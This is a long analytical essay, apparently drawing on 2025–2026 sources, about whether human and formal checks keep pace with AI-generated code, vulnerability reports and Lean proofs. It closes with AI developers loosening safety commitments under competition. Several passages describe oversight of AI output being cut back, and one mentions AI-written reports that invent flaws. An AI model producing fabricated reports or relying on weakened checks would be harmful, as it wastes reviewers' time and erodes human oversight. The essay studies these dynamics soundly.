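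If writing specifications becomes that much easier, more people will be able to state what they want, but they will still need time to decide what that is. A company that only wants to rule out crashes and forbidden actions can keep human time per item close to zero at almost any volume. But if it wants proof that each new feature does what its customers need, the minutes people spend on each specification will limit how many features it can check, even if the proofs themselves take no time.

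## What have organisations done to their checks as AI-written code multiplied?

Most companies have no formal gate for AI-written code. They rely on tests and on code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the main code. These checks are weaker than a strict gate, and a reviewer can approve a change after a glance. A proof checker has to check every step, so the recent history of tests and code review is less relevant to proof checkers than to the people who work around a formal gate. People who read specifications or sort out difficult rejections have limited time, as code reviewers do, and their employers have much the same options when the queue grows.

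### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of a mid-sized maker of business software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change, and merging it adds it to the main code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

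By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
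|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company got more human review in total after the surge, but also far more code that no person had reviewed. For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were about 310 after it. Of these, the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

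Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but the records can't show whether they did.

The company's overall figures also understated the delays for pull requests that people reviewed. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them avoided the slow queue for human review. Late in the period, the company began letting AI both review and approve some changes.

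Quality did not obviously drop with less human review. The merge rate barely changed, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes in the same code, but they also added new features at a similarly higher rate, so they seem to have been busier in general.

These measures are coarse. A lenient reviewer merges more, so a steady merge rate doesn't show that the reviewing was good. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so they may never undo changes that slowly make code harder to maintain. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Many of the lost reviews may also have rarely caught anything, in which case the company gave up little by dropping them.

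### More code, few extra releases

At that company, much of the extra code got through with less human attention, but across GitHub, a lot of the extra code seems to have stopped before it reached users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 people to match developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers with every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

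Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the formula is:

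output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the code arriving from the earlier stage and H is the human effort, and both start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. Output can rise further only if people put in more effort or the work requires less of it. The desk in the queueing model had a similar ceiling.

The estimate covers everything people do between writing code and releasing it, including deciding what customers want, so it doesn't measure review alone. A release can also contain any number of changes, so 30% more releases might contain far more than 30% more code. Still, if teams everywhere had dropped their human checks, the number of releases would probably have risen more.

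In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer advised managers to look for where people spend too much of their time and see how AI can resolve that. For a team whose slowest stage is review, this means having AI review the code as well as write it.

### Developers who don't always look

Developers can also commit a change without checking it, before any reviewer sees it. Sonar asked more than 1,100 professional developers about AI-generated code for a 2026 survey. According to its press release, 96% did not fully trust such code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Thirty-eight percent said reviewing it took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code.

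ITPro reported the second figure as fewer than half of developers reviewing AI code before they commit it. That overstates the finding, because a developer who checks nine changes out of ten does not "always" check, and a test or a colleague may still catch what they miss. Saying that developers do "not fully" trust AI code is also not much of a criticism, since few programmers would fully trust their own.

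Sonar also sells tools for checking code and uses the same survey to promote them, claiming that its customers are 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code. The survey is weak evidence of how much code goes unchecked, but it fits the records of the company above, where about a third of pull requests ended up with no human review.

Skipping or cutting back review is probably the most common response to rising volume, because nobody in charge has to decide on it. A developer with six changes to finish by Friday reads each one a little faster. Nobody announces this, so outsiders mostly learn of it when a researcher gets access to a company's records or when software fails publicly.

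### Amazon puts reviewers back

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages within a week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one that lasted six hours and stopped millions of customers from checking out or reaching their accounts. Amazon called its retail engineers to a meeting, and the Financial Times obtained the briefing note. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. It also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

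Amazon disputed much of the coverage, telling Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon said an AI agent in that incident had given inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such rule.

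Amazon tightened its checks for a time. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the measures as a large experiment in restoring human and procedural checks to AI-accelerated development. Particle.news reports that two people had to review each code change to the most critical services, engineers had to document their changes, and executives audited about 335 systems. Particle.news summarises other outlets' reporting, so these details are less certain than Amazon's statements to Fortune.

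The public record doesn't establish that weakened review let AI code cause these outages, though people often cite them as an example of this. In an internal note, Amazon linked AI to a series of incidents. It later reduced the number to one, and nothing published shows that it had removed a check beforehand.

The reset is better evidence of organisations tightening their checks. Amazon loses sales immediately when customers can't check out, so it bore a large share of the loss and had good reason to pay for more checking, as Intel did after the Pentium bug. A second reviewer roughly doubles the human time each change needs, which may be why Amazon limited the measure to its most critical services and to 90 days.

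### curl runs out of hours

Unlike Amazon, which has plenty of engineers to assign as second reviewers, the open-source project curl has a small core team, although its software for transferring data over the internet has billions of installations. In 2026 the team struggled mainly with reports of security flaws. It has to check each report before acting on it, much as it does a proposed change.

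In 2019 curl began paying people who found vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), who founded and still leads curl, credits the programme in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025, as many AI-written reports arrived, fewer than 5% did. One week in January 2026 began with seven reports in sixteen hours. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 16 January 2026, some described real bugs and took a good while to handle, but none described a vulnerability. curl ended the payments on 31 January.

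Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would stop people from inventing flaws. By April the invented reports had largely gone, but Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the total volume at about twice the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% of reports confirmed. The confirmation rate had at least tripled, so real vulnerabilities were arriving at least six times as fast. Ending the payments may have discouraged some people from making things up, but it can't explain why so many others began sending accurate reports, which is probably due to better AI models.

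According to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. The team can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist as soon as someone looks for the function. When the bug is real, someone has to work out whether an attacker could use it, and Stenberg thinks AI is still weak at judging that. Fixing a confirmed vulnerability is usually quick.

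In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying he was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The work also delayed other checks. In *Daniel's week* for 5 June 2026, Stenberg apologised for not reviewing more of the waiting code changes before a release.

curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Anyone who found a flaw that month had to wait until August to report it. The team feared an avalanche when it reopened, but *Daniel's week* for 8 August 2026 counts seven reports in the first week, of which one was a confirmed vulnerability. That was about the same rate as in May. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while".

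The relief was temporary, and *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026 describes a stretch of about ten reports a day. Even at three hours each, ten reports would take 30 hours, or nearly four people working full time. In response, curl has required people since 26 October to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone can help to assess and fix them, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Only more serious flaws are kept private. Over 90% of recent reports fell below that level, so curl gave up secrecy for most reports, and attackers can now read about minor flaws before a fix exists.

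Some people advised Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that the reports are typically accurate and that ignoring real flaws would leave users exposed. Some of curl's developers also sell support for it under contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases.

curl's pull requests are a closer parallel to a formal gate. In January Stenberg considered them much less of a problem than security reports, because nobody had to spend time on one until it had passed about 200 automatic checks. By October the number written partly with AI had risen steeply. Their quality was uneven, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had made. curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. The automatic checks saved the team a lot of work, but maintainers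 still had to work out whether a change was worth having and how it worked.

These steps reduced the number of items arriving at curl, which is n in the model, without lowering its standard for accepting a report or a change, or the care it took over each one. Curl also made exceptions for sources it trusted. In late August, Stenberg asked AISLE, a company whose AI had been finding real flaws in curl, to carry out a full security review.

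Rationing of this kind is probably less common than skipping review, and curl may be an extreme case even among open-source projects. HackerOne, which hosted curl's bounty, found that reports to curl rose sharply in the year before the payments ended, while those to similar programmes at Ruby, Node and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly. A company can also limit what its own staff submit, but the one in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* set a target to increase it.

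### Twenty-three thousand possible flaws

curl had to deal with what strangers sent. Anthropic has tried to hold back its own AI's findings so that maintainers don't receive more than they can handle. It uses Claude to search widely used open-source software for vulnerabilities. By May 2026 Claude had produced 23,019 candidates, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, and maintainers had fixed 97. The firms had therefore reviewed about 8% of the candidates, and fixes existed for fewer than one in 200.

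On the programme's dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts any distinct crash or suspected flaw as a candidate before anyone has assessed it. Some candidates are false, and others are real bugs that no attacker could use. A flaw counts as fixed only if the patch arrived after Anthropic's report, so the total for fixes leaves out anything that maintainers had already repaired on their own. These numbers therefore don't mean that more than 22,000 known vulnerabilities were waiting for a fix.

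Anthropic decides when to contact maintainers based on how severe the flaw is and how many reports they already have. This keeps maintainers from being overwhelmed with reports, as curl's were, but it moves the backlog to Anthropic. While Anthropic delays reporting a real flaw, the flaw stays in the software, and someone else with a similar model may find it.

Duplicates make such a backlog hard to count. The dashboard's totals for reported and acknowledged findings were lower on 2 November than a month earlier, because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated others it had made. Some maintainers had presumably received the same bug more than once. Stenberg's slides also list duplicates as a problem, since many people now run the same tools on the same code.

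Computers can do part of this work. If a report includes a program that triggers the crash, a computer can run it and confirm that the crash is real. Deciding whether the crash matters for security is harder to automate. Most projects have never written down precisely what counts as a vulnerability, so a person has to decide case by case.

### How much do AI reviewers miss?

If people can't keep up, a company can have AI do the reviewing. Of these responses, only AI review can easily grow with the volume of code, and it is probably becoming normal at companies that already pay for AI coding tools. At the company with the doubling target, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by April 2026. curl uses AI review bots alongside its human reviewers.

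Neither has published how many faults its AI reviewers miss. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* measures how many changes the AI reviewed, and notes that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such reviewers. The rate at which changes are later undone has stayed steady, which is reassuring, but it reflects the combined work of AI reviewers, human reviewers and tests.

The closest thing to a measured error rate on real code comes from AISLE's work on curl. AISLE (2026) reports submitting 29 findings in August, of which 28 proved valid. The source is the company's own press release, although Stenberg praises the accuracy of the findings there. AISLE's human experts also worked on them. One false alarm in 29, or about 3.4%, is below the 5% that some Microsoft developers said they could accept from a tool.

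A gate's reliability also depends on how many flaws it misses. AISLE made its 28 valid findings after other AI security tools had reported nothing more in the same code, and 24 of them were serious enough to receive an official vulnerability number. Three weeks after curl released fixes for the last of these, Anthropic's scanner sent the project an email claiming 45 more vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Even if only a few turn out to be real, a clean result from one AI reviewer doesn't mean that the code is free of flaws.

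As with Lean's proof checkers, a second AI reviewer helps only if it misses different faults from the first. Some evidence from outside software suggests that AI reviewers' criticisms overlap. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, but a panel of three AI reviewers raised only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel did.

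Code may differ from scientific papers, because a reviewer can run it and because programmers agree more about what counts as a bug than scientists do about what weakens a paper. A company can test its AI reviewer by planting faults in a sample of changes, as in mutation testing. If the reviewer catches 170 out of 200, it misses about 15% of faults of that kind, and the company knows this before it stops asking people to review the code.

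## Why did mathematics keep a strict gate as AI proofs multiplied?

While software companies were reading less of their AI-written code, mathematicians were asking for more formal proof. De Moura told Superinteressante that when someone writes to Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check it in Lean first. This is only a custom, but the longest AI proofs have hardly any other way to be believed.

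Checking proofs by hand was slow long before AI. Anthropic recalls that a prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took about a year to repair it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* ("If the question is how we can know that a mathematical solution…") describes the history of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof by Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson, then said they were 99% sure of it. Hales wanted certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to check the proof by computer, which ran until 2014.

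### From eleven years to eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of it, which Claude agents had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, so they were translating known mathematics into Lean. Even so, a community project that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started in 2024 to do the same job was planned to take several years.

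The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, which records which theorems depend on which, so that many agents can work at once and each can see what to prove next. A researcher occasionally told them what to prioritize. The job used about six billion tokens (word fragments) of model output.

In October OpenAI published several hundred manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the number as 722, while *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* (Mehta) gives 719. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, so those results still need human referees.

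On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he and Claude had worked on the proof for about six weeks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and said the work had produced more than 250,000 pages. A referee could reasonably have declined to review the proof under these conditions.

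### Checking the Riemann proof

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it could be exploiting a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean endorsed the statement.

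The first question was easy because Alpöge had not written the specification. He used the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The statement, which Xataka notes would fit on one line, is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year earlier, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.

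Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without an error for *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Community members used comparator and a second, independent tool to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement.

The fourth question mattered because people had found several soundness faults in Lean that summer. The communities therefore ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound.

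According to Sutherland's log, the checking took little time. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80. Both need a large computer, but many universities have one.

Sutherland also logged how he handled unfinished checks. Five files reached the default step limit of the checker lean4lean, so he raised the limit and reran them until they passed. An older version of con-leche could not process one construction in the proof, and he recorded that as no verdict instead of a pass. Lean's own kernel was still working through the full export when he updated the log on the evening of 20 November. The communities' statement the next day lists the kernel among the checkers that had examined the proof.

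Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose result he was checking. Anyone can download the proof and repeat the checks with other tools, so his choice of tool is less of a reason for doubt than it would be in an ordinary review. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated them with other tools and found no error.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) ("Lean community certifies Riemann Hypothesis proof"). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

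### Why more proofs made the gate more valuable

In the queueing model, people spend s minutes per item on the specification and d minutes on each rejection. For a famous open problem, people settle the specification once and use it for every attempt, so s is close to zero. A failed proof goes back to whoever submitted it, so d is zero for other mathematicians.

A strict gate saves more human time as the volume of proofs grows. Suppose a new prize attracts another 621 wrong proofs, and a mathematician needs two days to find the mistake in each. Checking them all would take one person 1,242 working days, or more than five years. If every attempt must include a Lean proof of the agreed statement, computers can reject all 621, and they could reject ten times as many just as easily.

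The gate also makes a proof more work to submit than to check. The Fermat proof took six billion tokens to write, while checking the even longer Riemann proof took minutes. By contrast, people sending security reports to curl could generate one in minutes, and the maintainers then spent hours on it.

Mathematicians also gain little by skipping the gate. A software team that skips it has a working program the same day, but much of a theorem's value lies in knowing that it is true, and others will doubt an unchecked claim for years. Waiting does little harm either, since hardly anyone needs a theorem urgently.

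Anthropic argues that formal proof may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI-generated results. It sells the AI that writes such proofs, so it benefits if people believe this. But Buzzard, who doesn't work there, agrees that checking AI-generated mathematics by hand is extremely laborious, and he expects automatic formalisation to reduce referees' work.

The community had also prepared. In a December 2025 discussion, members of the Lean community (2025) wanted to test the comparator tool thoroughly before anyone needed it for a claim about a famous problem. One member recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified proofs, others immediately found ways to cheat it. By June 2026, Lean (2026) was inviting anyone to build a proof checker and submit it to a public site that tests all submissions. The Lean site now lists checkers written in Rust, Haskell,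 C# and the typesetting language TeX.

### When the statement is still in dispute

Some AI results had less settled specifications than the Riemann Hypothesis. Each of OpenAI's manuscripts has its own theorem, so someone has to read each statement. At half an hour each, reading 722 statements would take 361 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work, even if every proof had already passed.

In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if AI writes it for them, since a valid proof doesn't show that the statement means what its author thinks.

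On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced by the proof before releasing it. Meanwhile, newspapers were reporting a claim that outsiders could not check.

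The committee later released the Lean code. OpenAI had called its result part of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the theorem establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the announcement and gives only one side of the dispute, but his objection doesn't depend on a mistake in the proof, because valid Lean code can still prove less than readers of the press release would expect.

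A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a different issue with OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The paper's argument may therefore not have been checked by a computer.

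Mathematicians want a proof to help them understand a result as well as establish that it is true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* names both certainty and understanding among the things proofs provide. Rubinstein has released a draft explaining the methods behind the Riemann proof, and within hours of the Yang–Mills release other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of the code. A strict gate lets people work on these explanations without doubting the result, but they still have to understand the proof themselves.

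### Mathlib still needs reviewers

Anthropic describes the Fermat proof as more than five times the size of Mathlib, which puts Mathlib at no more than 2.6 million lines. Axiom Math, a start-up, has since turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. This work and the Fermat and Riemann proofs total 46 million lines, at least 17 times the size of Mathlib.

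Mathlib's reviewers could not read all this. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, the Riemann proof alone would take 34,000 hours, or 17 person-years. But nobody had to add the Fermat or Riemann proof to Mathlib before accepting it. Both are separate libraries that build on Mathlib, and the checkers can test them without moving them into it.

A contribution to Mathlib has to be useful to other people as well as correct. Suppose an agent proves a fact about sequences of real numbers when the same argument works for points in any space with a notion of distance. The narrow version is valid, but the next person who needs the fact for complex numbers has to prove it again. If someone adds a second definition of an idea already in the library, theorems about one version won't automatically apply to the other. Reviewers look for these problems, as well as confusing names and proofs that will be hard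 to maintain. The proof checker can't detect any of them.

Liehr and colleagues also separate the two goals. They wrote their guide for mathematicians who want to verify their own results, and they say it isn't aimed at people who want to write polished code for Mathlib.

Mathlib's contributors disagreed about AI contributions even before the long proofs appeared. In September 2025, the Lean community (2025) discussed whether people should disclose AI use in proposed changes. Michael Rothgang wanted disclosure because the kind of help an author had received affected what he should look for in review. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, a maintainer speaking for himself, also thought disclosure would be useful. Another participant considered such labels irrelevant and preferred to ban anyone who flooded the project with poor work. In 2026 the community also ran a bootcamp for Mathlib reviewers, but this increases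 review capacity far more slowly than AI produces proofs.

AI may eventually take over some of this judgement. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, says that one of the company's Lean experts first had to teach its agents taste, but that they have since picked it up on their own. Outside mathematicians would have to use the Stacks code for a while before anyone could tell whether she is right.

Mathlib's slow review also supports the fast gate. The five theorem statements in Alpöge's project, with the definitions and results exported alongside them, came to 51,692 Lean declarations, compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof. If the definition of the zeta function were wrong, the proof could pass every checker without settling Riemann's question. Accepting AI-written definitions into Mathlib after only a brief review could therefore weaken checks on later proofs, even if the checkers remained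 equally strict.

### What software can copy

| What helps in mathematics | Does it hold for software? |
|---|---|
| People settle a short statement once | For general rules such as "no crash", but rarely for new features |
| The submitter pays for the proof | Only where a project or company demands one |
| Several independent checkers exist | For code proved in Lean, though the compiler and hardware can still fail |
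| A delay harms few people | Seldom, since customers wait for features and security fixes |
| An unproved result is worth little | No, because unproved code still runs |

Putting the burden on the submitter should be the easiest of these to copy. Danjou argues in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* that a proposed change used to show that someone had spent hours understanding a project. Now a contributor can produce one in seconds, and the maintainers do most of the work. The drawing tool tldraw stopped accepting changes from outsiders, and in February GitHub gave every project the option to do the same.

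A proof requirement would be more selective. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, Lorenzo Stoakes has given up several of his reviewing duties because poor AI-written changes make up about half of what he sees. If each change had to come with a proof that it caused no memory errors, a computer could reject many before he saw them. He would still have to decide whether the rest were worth having, much as Mathlib's reviewers do. Linux would also need a precise model of how its existing code uses memory, which would be a huge project.

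A company pays both the submitter and the reviewer, so moving work from one to the other saves money only if an AI agent can do the extra work more cheaply. The results from SPARK suggest that it often can for simple properties. But the company can still sell the program without the proof, and its customers may not notice the difference for months.

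## Do deadlines and competition loosen gates however easy they are to pass?

A mathematician who waits a month for a proof to pass loses very little, while a company that holds back a product for a month may lose customers to a rival that released at once. Some argue from this difference that how easy a strict gate is to pass doesn't decide whether it survives. Even with clearer error messages, a company loses more from a delay when the blocked work is more valuable or a rival moves first, and a long run of safe releases still makes the check look needless.

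### Delays that better tools can't remove

Suppose two companies are about to release competing products, and checking each one takes a month. The table uses made-up figures to show what one company loses. The £5 million is its own share of the expected damage from faults that the gate would have caught.

| | Rival waits | Rival skips the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | £1 million | £20 million |
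| The company skips the gate | £5 million | £5 million |

Each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is waiting or skipping. Both will therefore wait without any threat of punishment if each has good reason to believe that the other is waiting.

Now suppose a company that releases alone wins £10 million of new business. A company that skips while its rival waits now gains £5 million instead of losing money, so each company does better by skipping whatever the other does. Both skip and lose £5 million each, although they would have lost only £1 million each if both had waited.

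A faster gate changes the result. If the check takes a day instead of a month, and the costs and gains from timing shrink in proportion, waiting while the rival skips the check costs about £670,000, and releasing a day early is worth about £330,000. Both amounts are far below the £5 million of expected damage, so both companies wait. Much of the pressure from competition is pressure to avoid delay, and better proof tools can shorten the delay.

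But they reduce it only for products that meet their specification. If a product fails and the repair takes a month, the original figures apply again, and improving the checker doesn't help because the rejection was correct. Skipping the check also becomes profitable again if the products become ten times as valuable and the expected damage stays the same, because even a one-day check then costs £6.7 million against a rival that skips it.

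### How careful organisations drift

The example assumes that managers compare costs and then decide, but a gate can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes people at work as moving within three limits. Beyond one limit the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the last there are accidents. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the limit where accidents happen, even though nobody chose to be less safe.

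Backup protections make this harder to notice. If a hazardous process has several defences, breaching one usually has no visible effect, so people have little reason to restore it. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business, each trying to keep costs down, had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, and none could see how the decisions combined. Similarly, a software team that skips a proof for one urgent change will probably see no harm, because tests and code review catch most faults. Another team may cut back on tests because it assumes the proofs are still there.

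Rasmussen draws on court reports about Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and other disasters. Courts don't report on organisations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe, so this evidence can't show how common drift is. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation built from his theory, but this mainly shows that the theory is consistent.

Rasmussen also gives a reason to doubt that easier gates will help for long. When engineers widen a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up, as they did with radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars. Faster checks may likewise lead to more releases. Rasmussen considers the most promising remedy to be making the limits of safe operation explicit and visible to the people working near them, as a written specification can.

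According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding on launches and had consistently followed it before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. She had expected to find that managers had broken the rules. Engineers knew that hot gas could get past the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and they made repeated fixes. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which departures from a norm become normal inside an organisation.

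A run of successful releases is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If one release in a hundred would cause a disaster, the chance of fifty safe releases in a row is still 61%. After those fifty, a manager might reasonably question whether the gate has ever prevented anything.

Schedule pressure was only part of Vaughan's explanation. PSNet (2005), a US government site on patient safety, summarises two other causes from her book: knowledge stayed inside separate groups, and people minimised or dismissed unwelcome test results. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on whether the last fifty products were fine, but that record can still lead people to dismiss unwelcome results when they write the specifications or decide which products need a proof.

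### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The closest current evidence comes from AI companies' rules about when they may train or release a model. Managers decide by weighing test results and arguments, and no checker settles the matter, so these rules are not formal gates. But they set out in advance what should block a model, and the companies apply them to their most valuable products amid fast-moving competition.

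Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a dangerous weapon, and Anthropic pledged to pause development if it couldn't provide those safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before the slower laboratory studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a standard for security against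 the most capable state hackers. The research institute RAND defined that standard and calls it "currently not possible". Better tests would have helped with the ambiguity, but easier procedures would not have solved the other problems.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic changed the rule in anticipation, acknowledging that this had not yet happened. Semafor quoted an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

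This was a loosening by the definition used here, because the old policy would have blocked a future model without adequate safeguards and the new one might not. It is less clear how much changed in practice. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic extended it to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

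They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to. A formal gate has a similar weakness if the people who would suffer from a rejection also decide which specification applies.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were also critical at first but came to see the rewritten policy more favourably, partly because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

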